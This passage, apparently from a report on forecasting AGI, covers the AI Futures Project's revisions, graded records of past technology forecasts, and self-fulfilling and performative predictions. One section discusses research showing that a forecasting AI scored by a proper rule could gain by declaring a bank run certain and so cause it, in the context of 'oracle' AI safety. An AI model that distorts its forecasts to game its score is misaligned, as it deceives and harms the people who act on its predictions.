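The AI Futures Project's revisions pass the first part of Lakatos's test. The group moved its dates later during 2025. By February 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for fully automated coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. The group explained the change, built a new model and listed the measures it would track during 2026.

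They have done less well on the second part. In *AI 2027*, AI speeds up software research by a factor of 1.9 by the end of 2026. The revised model's forecast was much lower, and even its most aggressive version gave a chance below 4% to the factor of 1.7 that the group now infers from METR's assessment of Anthropic. The two factors may not measure quite the same thing, but if the estimate of 1.7 is right, the original scenario was closer on this measure than the revision.

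The original forecast looks worse on time horizons. In the 2025 model, a trajectory that matched the scenario reaches a time horizon of about three working weeks at an 80% success rate by the end of 2026. METR's newest figure is about one working week, probably at a 50% success rate. AI may therefore be speeding up research with shorter time horizons than the group had assumed it would need. The group was responding to real evidence when it moved its dates earlier again in November. The next test of that decision is whether the new model predicts the 2027 measurements better than the old one predicted those of 2026.

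People can also protect a claim by redefining its terms. Belsunces Gonçalves observes in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) that technologies with vague uses recover from disappointment more easily than narrowly defined ones such as insulin, because their promoters can rebrand them or promise something else. A company that had promised AGI by 2027 could say that AGI arrived with Astra. A sceptic can do the reverse by raising the standard for AGI whenever an AI system meets the old one.

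Either side can guard against this by saying in advance what would change its mind. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* does this for a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It rates three of the essay's predictions as on track, two as open, two as too early to grade, and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong. It also specifies what evidence would reverse each verdict.

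## What past long-range forecasts of technology show

The first predictions in *AI 2027* could be checked within a year, but a forecast of AGI for 2050 will take much longer to check, so it makes sense to look at how past forecasts over similar periods turned out. Writers have not agreed on a definition of "long-range", but the EA Forum's *Long-range forecasting* mentions ten years as one threshold. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, wanted to know how far it could rely on such forecasts. Muehlhauser searched old ones on its behalf for *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) and found it hard to learn much of value from them.

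### What eight judges made of *The Year 2000*

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, one of the most famous works of futurism. It listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright later asked eight experts to grade the list, and they judged about 45% of the forecasts accurate (Muehlhauser 2016, *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*). The best forecasts included the pervasive use of computers in business and satellite broadcasts to home receivers. The worst included human hibernation for months or years and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

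Vague wording made the grading difficult. The judges disagreed most about items such as new techniques for keeping physically fit, which could mean many things. Another forecast, from 1964, was that "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" would exist by 2000. Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests would count.

The scoring rule may also have been too strict. On Albright's five-point scale, 1 meant a truly remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 a good prediction that had come true, and 3 a prediction that had not come true yet. He counted a forecast as accurate if its average grade was 2 or lower. If seven judges gave a forecast a 2 and the eighth gave it a 3, it would average 2.125 and would not count as accurate. A forecast with even one 3 needed at least one judge to give it a 1.

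Few old forecasters stated probabilities. Kahn and Wiener came closer than most, writing that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list of 100 innovations. They described a shorter list of less likely innovations as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That means odds between 1:5 and 5:1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%, so Muehlhauser infers that they gave each of the original 100 a chance above 83%. If so, at least 83 of them should have come true on average, and Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident. But they might have rejected this reading, because they also wrote that their book was not an attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future.

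Even a fair score means little without a simple method's score to compare it with. In 1972, a forecaster predicted that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The Mauna Loa observatory measured about 370 in 2000. A straight line through its readings for 1959 and 1972 would have pointed to about 352, so the forecast was wrong but closer than the line. No one can run this test on the forecast of human hibernation, because there was no trend to extend. Expert opinion could have served as the comparison instead, but no one asked a group of experts in 1967 which of Kahn and Wiener's innovations already seemed obvious.

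Some precise forecasts are hard to check because the records are missing. One forecast from 1980 was that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000. Researchers commissioned by Muehlhauser found figures for other years but not for 2000, so they had to do some guesswork. He also doubts the forecasters had much reason to be careful, since few planned to check their forecasts later.

Old forecasts are even weaker evidence about which methods work, because hardly anyone compared methods in a controlled experiment. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, conclude from case studies that models do better than expert judgement. That may be right, but famous predictions are an unrepresentative sample, and people who build models may differ from those who don't in other ways that affect their accuracy.

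Finally, Muehlhauser worries that today's forecasters may differ from earlier ones. Many of his colleagues had practised estimating probabilities and knew to start from a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past. That could make them more accurate than Kahn and Wiener. But they wrote their questions in a hurry and often had no base rate to use, which could make them less accurate than the experts in a careful study. AI forecasters have much the same strengths and weaknesses.

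### From 14% to 76%

Researchers who have graded large sets of long-range forecasts report very different success rates. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, add a study of their own and summarise three others:

| Study | Subject | Years ahead | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues, 2013 | Technology in general | 11 or more | 14% |
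| Albright, 2002 | *The Year 2000* | 33 | About 45% |
| Parente and Anderson-Parente, 2011 | Mental health care | 30 | 72% |
| Kott and Perconti, 2018 | Military technology | 20–30 | 76% |

Much of the gap between the top and bottom rows probably comes from how the graders defined success. Fye's group required the event to happen within 30% of the forecast horizon on either side of the forecast year. Kott and Perconti required only that the technology exist by 2020. Suppose someone predicted in 1996 that armies would have a certain device in 2020, and they got it in 2005. Kott and Perconti would count this as a success, but Fye's group would count it as a failure because the device arrived 15 years early and they allowed only about seven.

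People who forecast AGI are usually trying to get the date right, so the stricter standard suits their purpose better. But even an excellent forecaster can score badly by it. For example, an event with a constant 3% chance each year has a median date 23 years away, but only a 21% chance of falling between 16 and 30 years away, roughly the range Fye's rule allows. A success rate of 14% is therefore poor but not absurd, and forecasters can better convey what they know by giving a range of dates with probabilities.

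Kott and Perconti took 81 statements about 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, including an adventure novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army technologists graded the statements. A statement counted as entirely true if the kind of system it described had passed its tests, was on sale, or was in use, even experimentally, anywhere in the world. The graders could also give partial credit, and the average score was 0.76.

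The scoring behind that figure was generous in some ways and harsh in others. Kott and Perconti rewrote statements such as "it is possible, if research goes well" as plain predictions, which removed any sign of how confident the forecasters had been. Two of the 81 statements contradict each other, since one puts an electromagnetic gun on an aerial gunship and the other says that no ground or air platform will have one. The graders also judged the statements about two years before 2020.

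Kott and Perconti think the most serious limitation of their study is that it did not count technologies that arrived without being forecast. A forecaster could therefore get a perfect score by being right about every weapon she mentioned, even if she never thought of the one that decided the next war.

Small samples are a further problem. Suppose 12 out of 20 independent forecasts come true. The success rate is 60%, but the forecaster's underlying accuracy could be very different:

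- If it were 36%, she would still have a 2.5% chance of getting 12 or more right.
- If it were 81%, she would still have a 2.5% chance of getting 12 or fewer right.

The 95% interval around 60% therefore runs from about 36% to 81%, so the forecaster could be untrustworthy or very good. Narrowing it to five points either side would take about 370 forecasts. The study of mental health care had only 18 forecasts, 13 of them right, so the interval around its 72% runs from about 47% to 90%. Someone tossing a coin would get at least 13 right about one time in twenty.

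These calculations assume that the forecasts succeed or fail independently. Many don't, because cheap electronics made dozens of predictions from the 1960s come true together. A hundred forecasts from one book may therefore provide much less evidence than a hundred unrelated ones.

Verdicts on similar sets of old predictions depend partly on the grader's standards. In *The track record of futurists seems … fine* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, drew on a grading of predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. The blogger Dan Luu also reviewed futurists' predictions and judged their record much more harshly. A grader who accepts the gist of a prediction will find more successes than one who insists on the details. None of the three writers was trying to make forecasts that strangers could grade decades later,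 so neither standard is clearly wrong.

### Twenty-five years of nuclear weapons and borders

Tetlock's early research on expert political judgement avoided most of these faults. In 1988 and 1997 he asked small groups of forecasters for the probability that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, after at least one test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked whether particular borders would change or regions break away. The last of these forecasts came due in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, give these Brier scores, where lower is better:

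| Question | Always predict no change | Base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

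The base rate in the table is hard to beat because Tetlock's team calculated it from what happened over the period, which nobody could have known in 1988 or 1997. Experts on nuclear weapons still beat it easily at 10 and 25 years, even though they spent only about a minute on each country. On borders, both groups beat the base rate, but the specialists did no better than the other group.

*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), a reply to commentators, also measured how well forecasters distinguished countries that went nuclear from those that did not. If one country of each kind is picked at random, there is about a 97% chance that experts forecasting 25 years ahead gave the higher probability to the one that went nuclear. For non-experts, the chance is 89%. On the same measure, accuracy for borders fell from 86% at five years to 75% at 25 years.

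This is probably the best evidence that anyone can forecast with skill that far ahead, but it rests on very few events. Only three countries on the list, India, Pakistan and North Korea, became declared nuclear powers between 1988 and 2022. Because Tetlock asked about two of them in both years, they account for five positive answers out of 42. India and Pakistan both tested weapons in 1998, Pakistan just after India, so those two cases were not independent. The experts' advantage shrank but did not disappear when the team rescored the forecasts as if Iran, Iraq, Libya and Saudi Arabia had also acquired weapons.

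Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that they gave the forecasters a reasonable chance by choosing subjects in which change was slow and rare but did sometimes happen. They had 13 forecasters in 1988, including 4 experts on nuclear weapons, and 34 in 1997, including 11 experts. With enough comparisons between specialists and generalists, the specialists would win some by luck.

One of the commentators, Daniel Treisman, suggested why expertise helped people predict the spread of nuclear weapons but not changes in borders. To build a bomb, a country needs certain technology and materials, and its leaders must want one enough to put up with sanctions. Specialists can study these conditions and check them country by country. Borders change for too many different reasons to be studied this way. By this account, expertise is most useful where causes follow a regular pattern that outsiders haven't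 noticed.

It is hard to say which of the two AGI resembles more. Forecasters can list some of its inputs, such as chips and money, much as a specialist can list the parts of a weapons programme. But the experts of 1988 knew what a nuclear weapon was and how several countries had built one. No company has yet built a system that everyone accepts as AGI, so forecasters cannot check their list of inputs against a past success.

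The same study included a question closer to AI catastrophe. In 1997 Tetlock asked how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The experts averaged 5% for the next ten years and 11% for the next 25, compared with 13% and 18% for the others. No one did, so the experts scored better with their lower estimates. A single attack in the first decade would have reversed the result. Both groups gave almost the same longer-range estimates, about 30% for the next 50 years and 40% for the next 100, so knowing which group had scored better would not help anyone choose between those forecasts.

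### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

People usually cite the record of AI forecasts as an embarrassment. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, used a database of 257 predictions about AI going back to the 1950s. They treated 95 as predictions of when machines would match human thinking, and gave each a single date. The most common forecast was that AI was 15 to 25 years away. They also tested the joke that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, and found no evidence for it.

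Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding, that experts' predictions looked the same as everyone else's, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column for whether the predictor was an expert. It did have one for whether the prediction relied on "expert authority", and the 62 entries marked in that column matched the number of experts in the paper. The comparison had therefore counted Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and several others as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that the finding rested on an error.

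Armstrong then sorted the predictions again, this time by who had made them:

| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

He warned that the data were very sparse. In the table, the old joke that AI is always twenty years away fits the predictions of people who had chosen to work on AGI fairly well, but only about a quarter of the predictions by other AI researchers fell in that range. Grace thinks the groups look fairly different, so some may know more than others.

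The clustering is a reason for suspicion, because a predicted date that stays the same distance away suggests that forecasters are choosing a comfortable distance instead of responding to evidence. A forecast of twenty years is close enough to interest an audience but can't be checked soon. Still, a prediction can resemble earlier failed ones and turn out to be right. A 2010 prediction that AI would match people within 15 to 25 years is still unresolved, because that period runs until 2035.

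The predictions in such a database are also not a fair sample of what researchers believed. AI Impacts points out that optimists are more likely to become AI researchers, and that optimistic predictions are more likely to get published. Most of the computer scientists Donald Michie surveyed in the early 1970s apparently did not expect human-level AI by 2014, but people rarely quote this correct forecast. AI Impacts concludes that AI predictions are less reliable than many other kinds, though they may still be fairly informative.

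Lists of famous mistakes are even more selective. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) collects 23 people whose AI deadlines passed between 1950 and August 2026, and all but one had expected progress too soon. The list includes only misses, as its compilers acknowledge, so it can't show how often forecasters are right. It also overrepresents predictions that were too early, because a prediction that machines will do something by 2020 can be proved wrong when 2020 ends, but a prediction that they won't do it before 2060 can be proved wrong today only if they have already done it. If AI arrives early, many predictions that it would take longer will be proved wrong at once.

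Admirers of futurists, by contrast, pick out the predictions that came true. In 2014, journalists praised Isaac Asimov for an essay he had written fifty years earlier about life in 2014. Kott and Perconti note that this praise was anecdotal, and they knew of no one who had measured how many of his predictions came true.

### The questions that have held up

Long-range forecasts have been most accurate for large quantities that change slowly. In 1980 forecasters expected the world's population to reach 6.35 billion in 2000. It reached a little over 6.1 billion, and many of those people were already alive in 1980.

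Forecasts about information technology have also done well. Albright's panel found about 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts on computers and communication correct, compared with less than half in every other field. Albright suggests this is because steady trends in cost and capability were already visible in 1967. Kott and Perconti found a similar split in forecasts made thirty years later, with an average score of 0.87 for technologies that gather, process or disrupt information and 0.65 for those with physical effects, such as guns and armour. Because two sets of forecasts from different decades show this pattern, it is more believable than either set's overall score.

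Running on computers does not by itself make AGI one of the more predictable technologies. Forecasters in the 1960s were far better at foreseeing how widely people would use computers than at foreseeing what computers would be able to do. Kahn and Wiener expected businesses everywhere to take up computers, and businesses did, because computers kept getting cheaper at tasks they could already do. Two years earlier, Herbert Simon had predicted machines that could do any human work, which needed abilities that no one knew how to build. Forecasts of how much computing power companies will own in 2040 are like Kahn and Wiener's prediction, while forecasts of AGI are like Simon's unless today's methods are already enough.

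The good records therefore give little support to a date for AGI, because they come from questions with a trend to follow or a known list of candidates. The bad records do not discredit such a date either. Simon, unlike today's forecasters, had no measurements of how AI's abilities had grown over several years. If nobody can foresee technology thirty years ahead, a sceptic who is sure that AGI will not arrive before 2060 has no better support than an enthusiast who is sure that it will. The old forecasts justify a wide range of dates, and particular doubt about anyone who claims 90% confidence that far ahead.

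Forecasters have started to build a better record. *Forecasting Our World in Data* describes a tournament in which Metaculus asked 20 selected forecasters and the public to forecast measures of technology and human development over the next century. Because the forecasters gave probabilities about published statistics, later researchers should be able to avoid most of the problems Muehlhauser complained about. They will have to wait until the 2030s to score the ten-year forecasts, and until the middle of the century to score the thirty-year ones. By then, people will probably know whether the AI Futures Project was right about AGI, so the record will come too late to help them decide whether to believe it.

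## Forecasts that change what they predict

The people who build, fund and regulate AI read forecasts about it and may act on them, so a forecast that was right when it was made can become wrong because people read it. By contrast, the experts who told Tetlock in 1988 which countries would become nuclear powers almost certainly had no effect on whether any of those countries did.

### Bank runs and traffic jams

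The sociologist Robert Merton named the best-known version of this problem in his 1948 essay *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*. In his example, a rumour spreads that a sound bank is about to fail. Depositors who believe it rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails because no bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once.

Forecasts can also be self-defeating. If a radio station predicts a traffic jam and enough drivers take another road, the jam doesn't form. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) traces the difference between self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts to how people respond to one another. Depositors in a bank run are "trackers", who do what they expect most others to do, while drivers avoiding a jam are "hermits", who do the opposite. An AI company that speeds up because it expects its rivals to speed up is a tracker, so a forecast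 of rapid progress could help bring that progress about.

Twenty years before Merton, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate public forecasts of the economy are generally impossible. If a forecaster changes her forecast to allow for people's reaction, they will react to the new forecast instead. She then has to change it again, and so on without end.

### A forecast that allows for its own effect

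Suppose a forecaster publishes the probability *p* that thieves will steal a dangerous AI model next year. Companies spend more on security when *p* is higher, so the true probability becomes 0.4 − *p*, or zero if *p* is above 0.4.

If she publishes 0.4, which is the risk when nobody takes extra precautions, the true probability falls to 0. If she corrects her forecast to 0, companies relax and the risk goes back to 0.4. She could go back and forth forever, as Morgenstern feared. But if she publishes 0.2, the true probability becomes 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, and her forecast is correct. A forecast is self-consistent if it remains correct after people react to it.

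Grunberg and Modigliani proved in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) that a self-consistent forecast, one that is still correct after people react to it, exists whenever the reaction is continuous and bounded. They were writing about the price of a commodity, but the idea is easy to see with probabilities. The true probability can't be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 1. If it changes without jumps as the published forecast rises from 0 to 1, the two must be equal somewhere along the way. Herbert Simon proved a similar result the same year for election forecasts that influence voters.

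The theorem does not guarantee that a forecaster will find the right number by correcting her mistakes. In the theft example, a self-consistent forecast exists, but the corrections alternate between 0.4 and 0 and never reach it. The philosopher Roger Buck read the theorem as describing a series of corrected forecasts that converges. In *Reflexive Prediction*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1965) called this reading a tempting mistake.

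Machine-learning researchers have since found the same problem in systems that make predictions about people. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a borrower more interest, which makes default more likely. The paper calls such predictions "performative", and calls a model "performatively stable" if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces. Companies often retrain a model when the data change, which is much like publishing a corrected forecast. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles on a stable model under certain conditions, one of which is that small changes in the model do not change people's behaviour too much. If companies in the theft example reacted half as strongly, so that the true probability was 0.4 − *p*/2, the corrected forecasts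 would be 0.4, 0.2, 0.3, 0.25 and so on, gradually approaching 0.27.

Palacio-Vera points out that a forecaster would need to know how people will react, including how far they will believe her, to go straight to the self-consistent number. If she publishes 0.2 but companies react only half as strongly as she expected, the true probability is 0.3. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

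### When one regulator decides

The theorem also fails if the reaction jumps at some threshold. Suppose that a regulator will intervene only if the published risk of theft reaches 0.3, and that intervening would cut the true risk from 0.5 to 0. No forecast is then self-consistent, because the risk stays at 0.5 after any forecast below 0.3 and falls to 0 after any forecast of 0.3 or more.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that a forecaster can get around this by choosing at random between two numbers. Here she would publish 29.9% six times out of ten and 30% the other four. The thefts would then happen 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of the time, almost exactly as forecast. But the risk each time would be either 50% or zero, and anyone who knew the regulator's threshold could work out which from the forecast.

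Perdomo also proves that an algorithm can learn to make forecasts that are right on average, even when the reaction jumps. The algorithm publishes forecasts over many rounds and records the outcomes, and it needs about four times as many rounds to halve its error. A bank with thousands of borrowers can use this method, but someone forecasting the arrival of AGI can't, because the event doesn't repeat.

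Jumps in the reaction to a forecast are probably more of a problem for forecasts about AI than for forecasts about commodity prices. A commodity market has thousands of suppliers with different thresholds for acting, so their total reaction changes fairly smoothly. But a few companies and governments make most of the important decisions about advanced AI, and it could make a large difference if one of them changed its mind.

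The forecaster in the regulator example still knows enough to predict the outcome. She could seal a correct prediction in an envelope, where the regulator couldn't react to it, just as hiding a prediction from Turing's contrary program removes the contradiction. She could also tell the regulator that the risk is 50% without intervention and zero with it, and she would be right whatever the regulator did. But she can't publish a single unconditional probability that stays correct. People's reactions rule out some public forecasts, but they don't make the future unpredictable.

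### Scores that reward influence

A proper scoring rule is supposed to make honesty the best policy, but this assumes that the forecast has no effect on the outcome. In the first theft example, where the true probability is 0.4 − *p*, the expected Brier scores are:

| Published probability | True probability | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.13 |
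| 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 |

Lower scores are better, so the forecaster does best by publishing 0.3, even though she knows the risk will then be only 0.1. This forecast is less accurate, but it also makes theft rarer, and rare events are easier to score well on.

The exaggeration happens to make everyone safer here, but a scoring rule rewards predictable outcomes whether they are good or bad. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a newspaper whose AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers react to the forecast, and 10%, 60% and 90% would each be correct if published. By the paper's formula, announcing that a run is certain would make its probability about 95%. The expected Brier score would then be 0.054, which is better than the 0.09 expected from an honest forecast of 10%, because lower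 scores are better. A newspaper that cared only about its Brier score would therefore do best to announce that a run is certain, which would probably cause one.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent. For questions with two possible answers, scoring rules can be designed to bring it as close to self-consistent as desired if the forecaster's influence is limited. They prove that this is impossible for questions with more than two possible answers. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also finds that strictly proper rules fail to deter manipulation. In Chan's model, users can audit the expert, and a simple class of rules removes the incentive to manipulate.

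Self-consistency isn't always worth aiming for either. In one of Perdomo's examples, the true probability is one percentage point above any forecast up to 50% and one point below any higher forecast. A forecaster who randomises between numbers very close to 50% will be right on average, but her Brier score will be about 0.25, the worst possible in this example. If she always said 0% or always said 100%, she would be off by one percentage point and score 0.01.

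For most forecasters today this is a minor problem, since one person's entry on Metaculus hardly changes anything. It would matter much more for an AI system whose forecasts millions of people followed. Oesterheld and colleagues considered this case because some researchers have proposed building "oracle" AI systems that only make predictions, hoping these would be safer than systems that act.

### What AI forecasts have changed so far

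The best-documented case of a self-fulfilling technology forecast is Moore's law, the prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling at regular intervals. Sarma and colleagues quote Gordon Moore calling it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep up with the curve. The American semiconductor industry's trade association used the law as the baseline for its technology roadmaps, which let chip makers, investors and governments plan around the same dates. Belief in the law helped sustain it only because engineers kept finding ways to make transistors smaller.

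There is much less evidence that AI forecasts change what they predict. Vice President JD Vance told Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* in a May 2025 interview that he had read *AI 2027*. He also said he did not know whether the United States could pause AI development if things went wrong, because China might not pause too. The interview is good evidence that the scenario got attention in government, but not that it changed a policy. Vance's remark about China also shows why the direction of any effect is hard to guess. A forecast that superhuman AI is close could persuade one official to slow development down and another to try to win the race.

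Companies also publish dates that are plans as well as forecasts. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Unlike an outside forecaster, the company can make this more likely by assigning staff and computing power to it. It also benefits from announcing an ambitious date, which may attract investors and researchers. The date is therefore good evidence of what OpenAI will spend money on, but weaker evidence of when it will succeed. If OpenAI also decides whether it has met the target, the date is even harder to use as a forecast.

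Belsunces Gonçalves argues that predictions of AGI attract the money and attention that keep AGI research going. He calls this "deep hype". Because it promises to transform civilisation at some vague later time, investors can't easily check it and can keep believing it for much longer than ordinary hype, which promises something soon and loses its appeal when the product disappoints. He notes that OpenAI raised what was then the largest funding round of any private technology start-up, although people still disagreed about what AGI was and whether anyone could build it.

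This is a plausible account of how some investors think, but Belsunces Gonçalves bases it on theory and on statements by AGI's promoters. He does not measure how much investment the predictions caused. Investors had other reasons to put money into AI companies, including very fast revenue growth. To separate the effects of forecasts and revenue, a researcher could look for times when well-known forecasts moved earlier or later without any news about revenue, and check whether funding changed afterward. Sarma and colleagues similarly say that optimistic forecasts may speed up AI development and pessimistic ones may slow it down, but they give no data for AI.

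If predictions do attract enough money to matter, more than one forecast may be correct. In the earlier toy model, where AGI needs four new ideas, the chance of finding them all within ten years was 14%, or 57% if research went twice as fast. Suppose investors will fund the faster research only if forecasters put the chance at 30% or more. A forecast of 14% would be correct because funding would stay the same, but a forecast of 57% would also be correct because investors would then fund the faster research. Nobody could choose between the two by studying AI alone, and a widely believed forecaster would help decide what happened. But if more money did not produce ideas any faster, the chance would remain 14% whatever she published.

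Forecasts could also slow AI development by strengthening the calls made in 2026 for a slowdown. If governments or companies do slow it, that will not show that forecasts were the cause. A company might delay a model because its staff believe a forecast, because testing revealed problems with the model's behavior, or because the company is short of chips. Attributing the delay to the forecast would require evidence of what the company would have done without it, such as records of how it made the decision.

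### A warning that people heed

A warning that leads people to prevent a disaster looks afterwards like a false alarm, so the most useful warnings can score worst for accuracy. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a disease forecast that prompts drastic public health measures. The disease then spreads less than predicted, and the forecast looks wrong largely because people acted on it. Ludwig von Mises's *The Ultimate Foundation of Economic Science* observes that people often consult soothsayers because they want to avoid a coming misfortune.

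Suppose a forecaster says there is a 50% chance of an AI disaster, and a sceptic says 1%. The government takes precautions and no disaster occurs. The forecaster's Brier score is 0.25 and the sceptic's is 0.0001, so the sceptic appears to have been far more accurate.

But the outcome may say nothing about which of them understood the danger better. Suppose that either the risk was 50% without precautions and zero with them, or there was never any risk. Both views predict that nothing will happen once the government has acted, so the outcome favours neither. If the government had done nothing and no disaster had followed, an observer who had trusted the two views equally should have lowered her credence that the danger was real to

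0.5 / (0.5 + 1) ≈ 33%

Reactions like these also make it harder for forecasters to improve. *Forecasts and Reactivity* (2014) compares weather forecasts, which do not affect the weather, with forecasts of the stock and art markets, which can affect prices. Weather forecasts became more accurate over time, while the market forecasts did not, despite far more data and better methods. This is consistent with the idea that reactions hinder learning but can't establish it, because meteorologists can also use the laws of physics.

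A forecaster can avoid looking foolish by making conditional forecasts. She might say that the chance of a disaster is 50% if the government does nothing and 1% if it takes certain precautions. If the government takes them and no disaster happens, only the 1% forecast counts. She then scores as well as a sceptic who thought a disaster unlikely either way, which is fair because they agreed about that case.

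The 50% was the reason for acting, but it is never tested. If she wants the government to act, she can say 90% instead, and if she succeeds, nobody will ever score that number. In principle, the government could discourage this by ignoring her advice at random one time in a hundred and counting her score a hundred times over on those occasions. She would then again expect to score best by reporting what she believed. No government would draw lots over whether to prevent a catastrophe, but it could do so for smaller decisions, such as which companies to inspect first.

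Conditional forecasts also need rules for deciding whether the condition was met. The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 assumes that nobody substantially and deliberately slows AI development. If a company delays a powerful model by three months for safety reasons, people could disagree about whether that counts. A forecaster who didn't set these rules in advance could blame almost any delay on a deliberate slowdown.

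Even a forecast with a clear condition does not isolate the effect of a policy. Governments are more likely to restrict AI when they have seen signs of danger, so disasters could be more common after restrictions even if the restrictions reduce the risk. Similarly, people in hospital are more likely to die than people at home. A forecaster could correctly give a higher probability of disaster if the government restricts AI than if it doesn't, and an official who took this as advice to do nothing would be making a serious mistake.

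Researchers can sometimes learn what would have happened under a different choice by looking at similar cases. During an epidemic, they can compare cities that closed schools early with cities that closed them late. AI developers can test a model in a closed environment with a safeguard switched off and see what the safeguard had been preventing. Such comparisons would help to check a forecast about one safeguard or one company. They would help far less with a warning of human extinction, because there is no second world where governments responded differently to the warning.

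## Using AI forecasts in funding and planning

Funders pay for forecasts to help them make better choices. If a funder would make the same grant whatever the forecasters told her, even a perfect forecast has no value for that decision.

### Two grants and a study

Suppose a funder can afford one of two grants. Grant A prepares for some AI capability. It does 100 units of good if the capability arrives by 2032 and none if it doesn't. Grant B does 60 units of good if the capability has not arrived by then and none if it has. The funder puts the chance of arrival at 30%, so the expected payoffs are:

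- Grant A: 0.3 × 100 = 30
- Grant B: 0.7 × 60 = 42

She should choose B. If *p* is the chance of arrival, the two grants are equally good when 100*p* = 60(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 37.5%. Above that, A is better.

Now somebody offers her a study that she thinks has a 40% chance of raising her estimate to 50% and a 60% chance of lowering it to about 16.7%. (Weighted by their chances, these have to average 30%, or she should change her estimate before the study starts.) She would switch to A at 50% and stay with B at 16.7%, and her expected payoff would be 50 either way. The study therefore raises her expected payoff from 42 to 50, so she should pay up to 8 units for it.

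No study could be worth more than 30 units to her. If she could learn for certain what would happen before choosing a grant, her expected value would be 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 60 = 72, which is 30 more than it is now. A study that could only move her estimate to 25% or 35% would be worth nothing, because B is the better grant at both.

The same study can be worth different amounts to different people. Suppose a second funder also starts at 30%, but her version of grant B does only 20 units of good. She already prefers A, and even at 16.7%, A is still at least as good as B. The study can't improve her choice, so she should pay nothing for it.

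A funder can also lose by trusting a bad study. If the study's results have nothing to do with AI but the first funder believes them, she will switch to A 40% of the time, even though A's expected payoff is still 30. Her overall expected payoff falls to 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 42 = 37.2, so even a free study would leave her worse off than no study.

In its *Request for Proposals* for AI forecasting tools, Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, asked for "action-guiding" forecasts, a standard close to this test. Its example was a candidate's chance of winning an election rising from 45% to 60%, which has no clear implication for what most people should do, even though the election matters. In the two-grant example, the same rise would not change the choice of grant, but a rise from 35% to 40% would.

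The 100 and the 60 are themselves conditional forecasts of what each grant would achieve, and the funder may know even less about them than about the date. If grant A would do only 60 units of good, the best choice changes at 50% instead of 37.5%, and the value of the study falls from 8 units to zero. She might learn more by paying someone to find out whether A works.

### RAND's advice to planners

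Governments have a harder version of this problem because they make many decisions at once and can rarely quantify the payoffs. Sarma and colleagues advise them not to plan around a single date for AGI. Language models drafted most of their review, so it is a better guide to RAND's position than to the facts it cites.

The review recommends using forecasts to decide which scenarios to prepare for. Defence planners disagree about how likely a war over Taiwan is, but they plan for one anyway. They look for scenarios that are plausible, would matter a great deal and would be hard to handle without preparation. The RAND researchers want agencies to treat an early arrival of AGI the same way.

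They would spend first on things that are useful whenever AGI arrives, such as staff who can evaluate AI systems. For other policies, the evidence that should prompt action depends on the policy:

| Policy | When to act |
|---|---|
| Security and safety | When an AI system shows a dangerous capability, before its release |
| Research, computing infrastructure and training | Continuously, whatever the forecasts |
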